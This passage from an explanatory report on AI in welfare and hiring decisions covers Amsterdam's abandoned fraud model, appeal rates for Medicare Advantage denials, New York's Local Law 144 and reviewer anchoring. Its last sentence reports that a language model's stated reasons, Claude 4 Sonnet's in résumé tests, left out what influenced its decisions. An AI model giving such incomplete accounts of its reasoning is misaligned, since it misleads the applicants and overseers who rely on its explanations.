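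The second reading is stronger, as long as nobody expects governance to make every project succeed. Amsterdam's precautions produced evidence that the model was unfair, even though they didn't make it fair. The bias tests before launch would have been misleading on their own, since the corrected model had looked acceptable, but the pilot on live cases revealed that it was still unfair.

The city's willingness to stop also mattered. Amsterdam had publicly promised fairness, had let journalists examine the model, and did not depend on it for revenue. A vendor with paying customers, or a government that has already counted the savings in its budget, would find it much harder to stop. Scrapping the model did not guarantee applicants fair treatment, because caseworkers with biases of their own went back to assessing them.

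### Appeals and explanations

Much less is known about appeals. There are no public figures on how often people challenge decisions made with AI in hiring or welfare, or how often they win. Colorado's right to human review starts only in January 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can yet use the EU's right to an explanation.

American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. In 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials of treatment that needed advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they appealed. Some insurers use algorithms in these decisions, but the figures don't separate out those cases.

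Out of every 100 denials, about 12 led to an appeal, and roughly ten of those appeals succeeded. The 88 denials that nobody appealed stood. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the insurers were probably right more often about these 88 than about the 12. But if even a quarter of the 88 were wrong, 22 mistakes went uncorrected, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. A high success rate on appeal can therefore be a sign of bad initial decisions as much as of a good appeals process.

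Rejected job applicants are in a worse position than these patients. A patient knows about the denial, usually has a doctor who can argue the case, and can still get the treatment if the appeal succeeds. An applicant may not know that software was involved, and somebody else may have the job by the time anyone reviews the decision.

Local Law 144 gives applicants very little help. The employer's notice must explain how to request an alternative to the automated tool "if available", but the rules don't require the employer to offer one. The notices are also hard to find. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for one and often didn't find it.

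The right to appeal may not reassure people much either. The Max Planck Society reports that in research on benefit recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. The research measured what people expect from appeals rather than how appeals turn out, but people who expect to lose are unlikely to appeal.

When a case does reach a reviewer, they may be drawn towards the original score if they can see it, as the participants in the hiring experiment were. An agency could keep the reviewer's judgement independent by hiding the score until they have reached a conclusion. It should also act on patterns in the appeals it loses, which the Australian government failed to do with Robodebt.

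An explanation can help an applicant correct a wrong date or add a missing qualification, but it can't prove discrimination, because that requires figures for other applicants. A language model's stated reasons may also leave out what influenced the decision, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the résumé tests.
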